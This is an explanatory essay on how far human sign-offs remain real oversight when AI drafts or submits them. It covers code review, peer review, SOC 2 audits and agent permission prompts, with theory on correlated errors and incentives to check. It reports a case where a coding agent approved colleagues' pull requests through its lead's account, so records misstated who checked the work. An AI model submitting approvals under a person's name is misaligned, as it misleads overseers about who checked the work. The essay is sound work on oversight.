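# Human sign-offs produced by AI: what approvals, code reviews and audits are still worth as oversight

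## What a sign-off is for, and the ways it can be given without a check

A sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person that a piece of work has passed a check and may go ahead. Software companies ask for one before new code enters a product, and scientific journals ask for one, usually several, before they publish a paper. A company's lenders and customers ask for one, in the form of an auditor's opinion, before they trust its accounts or its handling of data. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks on a computer, prompt their users for one before running a risky command. In each case, other people rely on the sign-off because they cannot or do not want to repeat the check themselves. Language models can now do much of the checking, and a person can sign the result without examining the work.

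Suppose a developer reviewing a colleague's code change copies it into a chatbot, asks whether it is safe to accept, pastes the answer into the comment box and clicks "approve". The company's records now show an approval in the developer's name, with a few paragraphs of well-written technical remarks. Terrible Software's *“ChatGPT said this” Is Lazy* (2025) describes a candid version of this habit, in which reviewers open with "ChatGPT thinks that" and paste the rest. The blogger complains that the author of a change wants to hear what the colleague thinks. Those opening words do at least tell the author where the opinion came from. If the reviewer deletes them, neither the author nor anyone who later consults the record can tell that the opinion came from a chatbot.

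### How the checks work, and who relies on them

In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for others to review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual process. The author submits the change to a review tool, which displays the lines added and removed (the "diff"). Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the cycle repeats until everyone is satisfied or the author gives up. Google, the company studied, handled about 20,000 changes every working day, mostly with one reviewer per change. On GitHub, a platform that hosts code, administrators can block any merge that lacks an approval from an account other than the author's. Teammates who build on the code rely on that approval, and the product's users rely on it indirectly.

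Peer review of research is slower and more private. An editor or conference chair sends a manuscript to experts, who usually stay anonymous to the authors and return a report with a recommendation. The editor relies on this report, and so do readers of the published paper, who usually never see it. This reliance can affect major decisions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial because of a paper, since retracted, whose data nobody could verify.

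Auditors cannot repeat every transaction of the company they examine, so they test samples and the company's own controls, then sign an opinion. The opinion covers the accounts in a financial audit, and the protection of systems and data in a security audit. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential documents for credit funds, prepared for a SOC 2 security audit after prospective clients asked how it protected those documents. Under SOC 2, companies should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but a second person need not review them. Bashi AI chose to offer its code review approvals as the evidence. Clients would therefore be relying on an auditor who relied on somebody having pressed a button in a review tool.

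Permission prompts for AI agents are the newest and most hurried of these checks. Before an action such as deleting files or reading stored passwords, the agent stops, shows what it is about to do, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The user's employer and anyone whose data the agent can reach rely on the answer. Of the 203 developers who answered the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. How often they did this was not associated with their general code-review habits. These are self-reports, but they suggest we can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check an agent's actions carefully before approving them.

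### Four jobs, and which of them need the person to have looked

A sign-off gives others information about the quality of the work. It also establishes who is responsible, deters the author from careless work, and keeps the reviewer's knowledge up to date. People tend to discuss only the first of these purposes, so delegating sign-offs to a model looks harmless or disastrous to them depending on how good they think the model is.

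An approval is informative only if something competent has examined the work, though in principle that need not be the person who signs. If a model stops more faulty changes than the developer would have, an approval copied from the model is better evidence than one based on the developer's own review. Well before language models, human approvals were already weaker evidence about faults than many people assume. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, yet the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review* (2026), cites another Microsoft study, in which Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. Reviewers more reliably supplied style corrections,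 small improvements and questions about intent.

In the simplest sense, a person can be responsible for a change without having examined it. An engineer interviewed for *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) said that if bugs get through, the code's author is accountable, and so are the seniors who passed it. That holds whether or not the seniors read the code. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, defines accountability more strictly, as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify what was done, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A reviewer who pasted a model's verdict can take the blame but cannot explain why the change looked safe, except by pointing at the model. Naito uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people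 in this position, who absorb responsibility without having had meaningful control.

Deterrence depends on authors expecting someone to read their code. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Four months after making review mandatory, another team reported in *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) that it reminded programmers that other people would see and use their code. The effect can continue for a while after reviewers stop reading the code, until authors notice.

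Whether a model can deter in the same way is less clear. In February 2024, Alami and colleagues ran four focus groups in which engineers discussed reviews of some code, first by their peers and then by ChatGPT. The shared responsibility that had formed among the engineers broke down when they discussed ChatGPT's reviews, and the researchers concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM" (a large language model). The sessions were role-played among strangers and used an early model. A model that reliably sends back sloppy work still deters it to some extent, because the author loses time redoing it, even if their reputation doesn't suffer.

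Building the reviewer's knowledge is the one purpose of a sign-off that cannot be met without looking at the work. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reduces review to whether the reviewer could maintain the change if its author were no longer around. A reviewer becomes able to do that by reading the change. Earlier studies surveyed in *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) found that knowledge passes both from author to reviewer and from reviewer to author. Pasting in a model's verdict without reading the change adds nothing to the reviewer's knowledge. The loss probably compounds, since someone who has stopped following the code is less able to judge the next change or to notice when the model has got one wrong.

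### Four cases behind one record

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is only a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. The distinction is older than AI. One practical test of substantive review is whether the reviewer examined the work closely enough that a fault could have changed the verdict. The record does not show this, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same entry as one who never opened it. Even a silent approval, meaning an approval of a code change with no written comment from the approver, therefore proves little by itself.

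Four different things can lead to the entry. First, the reviewer may have done a substantive review unaided. One of the two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that such reviews mattered when the engineer tested the change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values, and added little when the engineer only read the diff.

The reviewer may also have done a substantive review with AI help. Kopnicky (2026) describes doing this in a post on a Haskell programming mailing list. The model quickly lists several issues. Kopnicky checks each one against the code, finds that some are not issues, then keeps reading and often finds major problems that the model missed. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) describes a similar practice in peer review. The organisers of BOSC 2026, a conference on open-source software for biology, gave reviewers AI-generated scores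 and comments as optional reference material and left the final scores and decisions to people.

In a delegated review, an AI model makes the judgement, but a person submits it, or allows it to go out, under their own name. Bashi AI is an extreme example because an agent also submitted the approvals. Manji, the technical lead, ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in parallel, and one of them reviewed colleagues' pull requests and approved them through Manji's GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company made 263 merges into its main branch, excluding those of an automatic updating bot, and every one had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted as Manji. Manji had made the decision in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but nobody recorded which, so the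 71 can't all be counted as delegated. In 57 of them, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, although the record shows one person approving another's change.

The remaining possibility is the rubber stamp, where someone approves work with little or no examination, whether or not AI is involved. A person who delegates a review to a model may have looked at the work just as little, but the model did assess it, so a fault had some chance of stopping the change.

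The line between AI-assisted and delegated review is less clear than these definitions suggest. The other engineer at Bashi AI used review agents that read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then read the findings and the draft, and decided whether to approve. In one such review, the engineer found a test that failed in three of five local runs although the automatic checks had passed. But as Manji observes, this kind of checking covers only the problems the agent raised, and the engineer may well overlook whatever the agent overlooked. The engineer could judge any fault the agent reported, but a fault it missed could change the verdict only if the engineer looked further. One approval can therefore be substantive for some faults and delegated for the rest. To limit such delegation, the rustc-dev-guide's *Reviewing with LLMs* tells reviewers of the Rust compiler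 to treat a model's review as advisory and to merge nothing unless they are confident in that part of the code.

Two well-known habits lead reviewers to sign off based on an AI's verdict instead of their own check. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely because it is usually right. For example, a reviewer may stop opening the files after the AI has given fifty sound verdicts. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a reviewer who has watched a test fail may approve the code anyway because the model found no problem.

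### Why a delegated review is hard to recognise

Managers and auditors have always had rough ways of spotting a rubber stamp. The approval comes within seconds, or the change is enormous and the only comment is "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Delegating the review to an AI model removes these signs, because the model produces plausible comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classified 4,789 review comments on pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents. Bare approvals like LGTM made up 18.9% of the human comments, while 39.5% of the AI comments were file-by-file summaries that did not judge the change. The AI reviewers posted openly as AI, so the study does not measure delegation, but a person who pasted such a summary would appear to have gone through every file. Much of what a delegating reviewer pastes will still be worth reading, since 57.4% of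 the AI comments raised a real concern, compared with 73.9% of the human ones.

On 14 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of between 459 and 870 characters. Ten years ago, anyone working from the records could have taken those reviews as decent evidence that the engineer had read the pull requests. But one of the company's two engineers had said that agents drafted such reviews for a person to check, and Manji could not establish how closely anyone had checked these eight. In peer review, outsiders have even less evidence because the reviewer is also anonymous. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) describes the combination of anonymity and undisclosed AI use as a standing threat to trust in the system.

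A sign-off can be openly delegated to AI. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's own AI reviewer, submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the option as off by default. These approvals appear under Copilot's name, so anyone relying on them can decide how much weight to give them. GitHub's 2026 guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent, but that figure covers only visible agents and so misses AI verdicts that people paste in as their own.

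### A better check under the wrong name

None of this settles whether delegated review makes anything less safe. A tired developer may skim a change that a model would examine line by line, and research on human review gives little reason to idealise it. Monperrus argues that inspection by agents will supersede inspection by people. Naito objects to the general idea that AI can verify AI, because a probabilistic checker itself needs verification, so a person who relies on it to approve something certifies work that nobody has reviewed. That argument would also rule out human review, since human reviewers are fallible too and few organisations verify them. The objection is sound where it concerns the sign-off, which may misstate who checked the work even if the delegated review is a better check than the tired human one it replaces.

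A sign-off that misstates how the check was done matters because people rely on it when choosing their other precautions. A rule that asks for two reviewers assumes that the second will catch some of what the first lets through. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they miss the same faults, the second adds less than its own record suggests. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues foresaw the worst version, in which the author generates faulty code with a model and a reviewer short of time gives it to the same model, which misses the fault because the fault was its own. An organisation can add a different check if it knows that both steps went through one model, but it has no reason to if it sees only two human names. Reviewers seem to care about this too. The 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that before they approve AI-written changes, they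 give more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations.

The quality of a check has to be measured, whoever performs it. The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of faulty items that a reviewer stops. An organisation can estimate it by planting known faults, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so a second measure is needed. This is the likelihood ratio of an approval, the rate at which the reviewer approves sound work divided by the rate at which they approve faulty work. At a ratio of 1, an approval carries no information. Both measures describe whoever or whatever actually made the judgement, so they mislead if the record names someone else. The same problem arises in scalable oversight, the research on methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not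 judge unaided. If the human judge in such a scheme asks another model without saying so, the scheme depends on that model's judgement while its designers still count it as a person's.

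## Theory: what an approval tells you, and when a reviewer stops checking

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a piece of work is sound after an approval equal the odds before it multiplied by the approval's likelihood ratio, which is the share of sound work that gets approved divided by the share of faulty work that does. Suppose that 10% of the code changes reaching a team's reviewers are faulty, so the odds that a change is sound are 9 to 1. A reviewer who checks the changes approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, so an approval raises the odds to 28.5 to 1, and 3.4% of the approved changes are faulty.

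The ratio describes the checker, but the 3.4% also depends on how often the submitted changes are faulty. If only 1% of changes were faulty, the same checker would leave faults in 0.3% of the approved ones. A team's approved code may therefore rarely break because its authors are careful, even if its reviewers catch nothing.

Many teams ask for two approvals. If the second checker is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently of it, the second approval reduces the share of approved changes that are faulty from 3.4% to 1.1%. If both approvals come from the same AI model and it gives the same verdict each time, the share stays at 3.4%, because the second approval catches no additional faults.

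Suppose the first approval comes openly from an AI model and the second is supposed to come from a person. People who do their own review are as good as the model and make mistakes independently of it, but half of the second reviewers secretly paste in the same model's verdict. The share of faulty changes is then 2.3%. The record shows that a model and a person approved every change, so anyone calculating from it would still get 1.1%.

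| Source of the approvals | Faulty changes approved, out of 100 | Sound changes approved, out of 900 | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| The same AI model twice | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| An AI model, then a person who pastes its verdict half the time | 19.5 | 834 | 2.3% |

Once the model has approved a change, a person who pastes the model's verdict will always approve it too, so their approval adds no more information than that of someone who approves everything unread. If half the reviewers do this, the likelihood ratio of the second approval falls from 3.2 to 1.5. It falls because these reviewers repeat the first model's errors. If they had used a different model that was equally good and made independent errors, the 1.1% figure would have been correct, even though the record named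 the wrong reviewer. But the record doesn't show which model they used.

### Why reviewers who never confer miss the same faults

Even when every reviewer reads every change, two approvals are probably worth less than this multiplication suggests. Engineers worked out why in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, a way of making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. The engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

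Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They defined the difficulty θ of an input as the probability that a program fails on it when its programmer is picked at random from everyone who might have done the job. Two programs whose programmers are picked this way both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, θ² equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be only the square of the average, so the variance is the excess of joint failures. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

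The same reasoning applies to reviewers if some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose reviewers miss 15% of easy faults and 90% of hard ones, and one fault in five is hard. On average they miss 30%, as in the example above. But two reviewers both miss a fault 18% of the time, twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. As a result, 2.2% of the changes they both approve are faulty, even though both did everything asked of them.

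These numbers are invented, but they make secret delegation look less harmful. If the faults that are hard for people to spot are also hard for the AI model, and half of the second reviewers paste its verdict, the figure rises from 2.2% to 2.8%. That is a much smaller rise than from 1.1% to 2.3%, and much of the gap between the record and reality would exist without any AI.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification, for deciding when radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared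 the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, and on some test cases eight programs failed together. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

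Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study's main limitation here is that the students wrote programs and did not review them. Still, Eckhardt and Lee's argument needs only some variation in difficulty, and it is very unlikely that all faults are equally easy to see.

Large differences in method can reduce the overlap. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that use different development methods and showed that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from further work on correlated failures that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not help much. In code review, a second reviewer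 who runs the change with awkward inputs therefore probably adds more than one who rereads the same lines.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the theory to a different pair, the author of the code and its checker. For each situation x, let b(x) be the chance that the author introduces a certain kind of flaw, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it if it is there. Then:

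chance that a flaw gets through = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the author tends to make the mistakes that the checker tends to miss. Ghanem argues that this is likely when both are AI models that share training data, an ancestor model or a training procedure. A model tends to produce code that it would classify as correct, so it also tends to approve that code when checking it.

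Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the author's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means independence. Suppose a model misses 30% of independent faults but 60% of the faults in code it wrote itself, a ratio of 2. If 10% of its own changes are faulty and it approves 95% of the sound ones, 6.6% of the changes it approves will be faulty, compared with 3.4% if it missed only 30% of the faults. A single approval can therefore mislead in the same way as a pair if the organisation measured the checker on other authors' mistakes.

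Existing standards treat independence as a matter of organisational structure. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, specifies technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet these requirements while licensing the same AI model. He proposes measuring independence for each pairing of author and checker, separately for each type of fault, and again whenever either model changes.

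Ghanem expects people and AI models to share fewer mistakes than models of the same family do, but does not take this for granted. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Ghanem treats how much this matters in code review as a hypothesis to test, along with the larger claim that models which write, defend and attack software will all fail together.

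People can also misjudge how much their information overlaps with an AI's. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes how radiologists treated an AI's reading of a scan as separate evidence, although both had often looked at the same information. Moehring calls this double-counting. A slightly weaker AI can sometimes help more if it draws on information the person lacks. The likely equivalent in code review is a developer who feels reassured when the AI agrees, even though both read the same diff and neither ran the code.

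### When reading stops being worth the trouble

All of this takes it as given that somebody makes an effort. Whether they do depends partly on how likely they are to find anything. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, q the reviewer's catch rate, B the reviewer's personal stake in catching a fault, and c the cost of checking an item. The stake can include pay, praise and the avoidance of blame. A reviewer who weighs only these things will check if

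p × q × B > c

Suppose the catch rate is 0.8 and the reviewer values the time a check takes at 2 units. Checking is then worthwhile only if the stake exceeds 25 units when 10% of items are faulty, or 250 when 1% are. Reviewers have to guess p, the share of faulty items, from experience, and a long run of sound changes will lower their guess. Some automation complacency may therefore be a sensible response to a good record rather than a failure of attention, but it leaves reviewers poorly prepared if the quality of the work drops without warning.

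If the reviewer also has a free AI model with a catch rate of 0.7, reading the change helps only when the person catches a fault that the AI missed. If the person would have caught everything the AI catches, reading raises the joint catch rate from 0.7 to 0.8, so at a fault rate of 10%, the stake needed to make the person read rises from 25 to 200.

That is a pessimistic case, because it assumes the person would catch everything the AI catches. If their misses were independent, the person would catch 80% of what the AI let through, and a stake of about 83 would be enough. A reviewer whose blind spots differ from the AI's can catch more of what it misses, and so has more reason to read. Both advantages shrink if reviewers come to depend on the AI and begin to miss the same errors it does.

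Skipping a reading is sometimes the right choice for the company. Suppose a fault costs the company 1,000 and a reviewer's reading raises the chance of catching it by 0.1. At a fault rate of 10%, the reading saves the company 10 on average and costs 2, so the company wants it done. A reviewer with a personal stake of 100 gains only 1 from reading and will skip it. At a fault rate of 1%, however, the reading saves the company only 1, so the company should also prefer to skip it. The remaining harm is that the record misleadingly implies someone did the reading.

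*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues from practice that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for reviewers who mean to be careful. In research it discusses, people engaged more when checking took less effort, which lowers c in the inequality, or when the consequences of an error became more salient, which raises B. Telling reviewers to be more careful does neither, unless they expect somebody to find out whether they were. Meanwhile, c may be rising. The book cites a report that agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week that people still have to approve, so time spent on one is taken from the others.

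### Handing the work over, with or without a check

The inequality treats checking as all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The task can be anything with a right and a wrong outcome, including a review. A worker who finds an error in the AI's answer redoes the task without the AI.

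The worker gains if the task succeeds, loses if it fails, and puts in all the effort. Each further round of checking finds fewer errors than the last and is more burdensome. Workers differ in how much effort they need to do the task themselves and in how well they spot the AI's errors. They know their own abilities and how often the AI is right. The organisation cares more about the outcome, relative to the worker's effort, than the worker does. It judges the worker by results and does not control how the worker reaches them.

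Under these assumptions, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed to the AI, so it is best to hand over either none of it or all of it. This gives three regimes: manual work, pure delegation (accepting the AI's answer unchecked) and verified delegation. Small differences between workers can put them in different regimes.

In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so a worker who accepts the AI's answer unchecked loses 1.4 units on average through worse results. Of two workers who are both poor at spotting the AI's errors, one who needs 1.3 units of effort to do the task does it by hand, while one who needs 1.5 gives it to the AI and doesn't check the answer. The two workers are nearly identical, but the second's success rate is ten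 percentage points lower.

A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, a worker who hands over the task loses only 0.7 units from worse results. Poor checkers whose effort cost lies between 0.7 and 1.4 now stop doing the work themselves, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Workers who were already delegating without checking improve from 65% to 70%. Whether the organisation gains overall depends on how many workers of each kind it has. Dell'Acqua's earlier *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes the same tension in a formal model, where more accurate AI weakens the incentive to make an effort and can lower joint performance.

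Good checkers do well throughout. With the original 65% AI, a worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task alone, and who scores 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale of checking ability, succeeds about 79% of the time, which is more often than either the worker or the AI could alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability to check matters more than the ability to do the task quickly. They also find a middle range where a worker's checking improves enough to make delegation attractive to the worker but not enough to make it good for the organisation.

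The sudden jumps seem the least secure of these results. When the model includes a rising penalty for relying heavily on the AI, some workers delegate only part of their work, and the change between regimes becomes gradual. The loss from delegating without enough checking remains in every variant tested, and it grows if workers overestimate the AI. Tight time limits also push workers towards delegating or towards checking less.

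The theory has been applied to little data. The paper fits it to one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings, who matched the expert labels in 44.7% of 38 cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. From these figures and the time taken, the paper infers that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do best working without the AI. It presents this as a demonstration of how to set the parameters, but the exercise does not test whether people behave as the theory predicts.

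Larger bonuses for good outcomes help with some workers but lower the organisation's return on others. Paying workers to check has a clearer effect, because more of them verify and fewer see their results get worse. For example, with a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, a worker who needs 2 units for the task starts checking at an ability of about 0.13 instead of 0.17.

This remedy requires the organisation to observe whether reviewers are checking the work, which is difficult when they can paste in an AI's comments. A company that paid for detailed reviews would pay reviewers who pasted AI comments at least as much as those who wrote their own.

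The theory also covers workers who care about more than pay, if they care about the outcome. Someone who would be ashamed to let a fault through has more than 14 units at stake. If that stake doubles, so does the effort they will put in before handing the task over unchecked, from 1.4 units to 2.8. The theory doesn't cover a reviewer who thinks it dishonest to sign something unread, whatever the outcome, and who might go on reading after the AI had become the better reviewer. It also doesn't cover a reviewer whose main concern is to avoid holding up a colleague.

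### Paying people to catch rare mistakes

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School looked at the same problem from the employer's side. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI's errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people checking its work rises sharply. Even where careful human checking of a better AI would produce the best results, a sensible firm might therefore put off adopting it, run it unsupervised and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

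*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats this result as a special case of a more general one. In its setting, an AI's answer is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which determines the chance of catching an error, and submits the AI's answer if they don't catch one. The firm sees whether answers are correct but not the worker's effort.

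In a simple version, a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs the worker e²/2. If the firm pays R for every correct answer, extra effort raises the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, which happens in a fraction p of cases, so the worker's best choice is e = p × R. To get an effort of 0.8, the firm has to pay 8 per correct answer when the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 when it errs 1% of the time and 800 when it errs 0.1% of the time. That effort costs the worker only 0.32, and nearly all of the firm's spending goes on answers that the AI got right unaided.

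The paper proves that with any linear payment of this kind, and workers who are indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Pay based on random spot checks, overall accuracy or agreement with other workers also ultimately depends on how often the answers are correct. For every such rule that never pays less for more correct answers, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

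The general result is weaker than it sounds, however. For a risk-neutral worker, the guaranteed growth is only proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, this lower bound doubles, while the bound for linear pay increases tenfold. A firm with a well-designed bonus might be able to afford alert reviewers for longer than the word "collapse" implies.

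Yin and colleagues also assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines. This matters a good deal for professional sign-offs. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time and the firm could fine the worker 80 for each wrong answer. The worker would again choose an effort of 0.8 and would submit a wrong answer in only 0.2% of tasks, so the average fine would be 0.16 per task. A large fine can cost little on average if the reviewer rarely has to pay it. The threat of losing a licence or a job works in roughly this way for auditors and engineers.

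Heavy penalties also have drawbacks. Somebody must discover the fault and trace it to the reviewer, which may take years. A reviewer who faces ruin for missing a fault and gains nothing by approving may also start rejecting sound work, or refuse to sign anything. The catch rate would improve, but the approved work would no longer be worth as much as the rejected work.

Bastani and Cachon suggest making the AI's weaknesses predictable. If it errs in 1% of cases overall but all the errors fall in a known tenth of the work, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. In the earlier example, a stake of 25 would then be enough to make someone read that tenth, whereas a stake of 250 would be needed if the errors could be anywhere. In Wharton's summary of a later discussion, Cachon calls knowing when to trust the AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing its work and fixing it. Cachon also recommends making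 inspection quicker, which lowers c.

Yin and colleagues instead make the reward independent of the AI's error rate. On a small share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the firm already knows the right answer, deliberately makes the AI give a wrong one, and pays the worker a bonus for correcting it. In review, these would be changes with seeded errors. The worker doesn't know in advance which tasks are sentinels and so has a reason to make an effort on all of them.

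In the simple version, the worker's effort now equals the share of sentinel tasks multiplied by the bonus. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 16, the worker chooses an effort of 0.8. The firm then pays an average of 0.64 per task in bonuses, plus the cost of preparing the sentinels, and neither amount changes as the AI improves. Paying for correct answers would cost about 80 per task at an error rate of 1%.

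In theory, the scheme works because the results of the planted tasks reveal effort that the firm can't observe directly. But the firm normally has to control the AI that the worker uses, and it has no such control when reviewers secretly delegate their reviews. Suppose a reviewer pastes each change into an outside chatbot that catches 70% of the planted faults, and the chatbot's misses are independent of the reviewer's. Most of the bonus now comes from the chatbot's catches, and the reviewer's own effort drops from 0.8 to 0.24.

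To restore that effort, the firm would have to raise the bonus from 16 to 53. If the chatbot caught 95% of the planted faults, the bonus would have to be 320. The required bonus again grows explosively, this time as the chatbot's miss rate on planted faults falls. The firm still gets a high catch rate on faults like those it plants, which may be all it wants. But it doesn't get a person who has read the change, and it learns little about real faults that the chatbot misses. Yin and colleagues mention that a firm without control of the AI can select tasks that the AI gets wrong, but the firm would have to know which AI its reviewers were using.

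They also assume that workers are identical, that the firm knows how accuracy depends on effort, and that sentinels are hard to recognise. In their experiments, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The workers were simulated from the same formulas, so these results show what the scheme could save if people behaved exactly as the theory predicts.

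*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a client who gives a task to a service and pays it a share of the result's value. The service secretly picks either a cheap, limited AI model or an expensive, more capable one, and decides how much computation to spend. The client sees only the quality of the result. If the cheap model is the first to become worth running as the service's share rises, there may be a threshold at which the service abruptly switches to the more capable one. For some pairs of models no share is large enough to cause the switch, while for others the more capable model is such good value that the service uses it whatever the share.

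A reviewer faces a similar choice between pasting an approval quickly and reading carefully, where careful reading is the expensive tool. The comparison suggests that a small increase in rewards may not change the reviewer's choice, because the reviewer remains below the threshold. The comparison is limited, however, because Sreenivas and Larson's client learns the quality of the output and pays accordingly, whereas a team often learns how good an approval was only when something breaks. Until then, the reviewer would earn the same for a careful approval as for a pasted one.

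In all of these contracts, the only motives are money and effort. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That probably depends on the norm. Pride in catching a fault has the same weakness as a bonus, since the chance of earning it shrinks with p. But the belief that one should read what one signs doesn't depend on p, and neither does the wish to understand the code. Someone who will have to maintain a change next month benefits from reading it even if the AI has missed nothing, unless they expect to leave the maintenance to an AI as well.

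## Experiments on people who check AI work

People supervised automatic machinery for decades before any of it could write code, and researchers who studied them found much of what the theory predicts. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed to monitor them and step in when something went wrong. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow every decision of a computer that works faster and takes more into account, and so can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is also a poor basis for overruling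 it.

Even an operator who would recognise a fault may not be looking when it appears. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. One traditional remedy was to make operators write the readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise paste in a chatbot's comment without noticing what it says.

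Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that automation complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led people to overlook problems the machine had not flagged and to act on wrong advice. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

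Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation helps make sense of these failures, because neither practice nor a warning to stay alert removes the competing tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A developer who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a project is in much the same position as the operators in the complacency experiments.

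### One dangerous command among routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on developers in roughly this position. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the experiment while deciding whether to replace most permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode inspects each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

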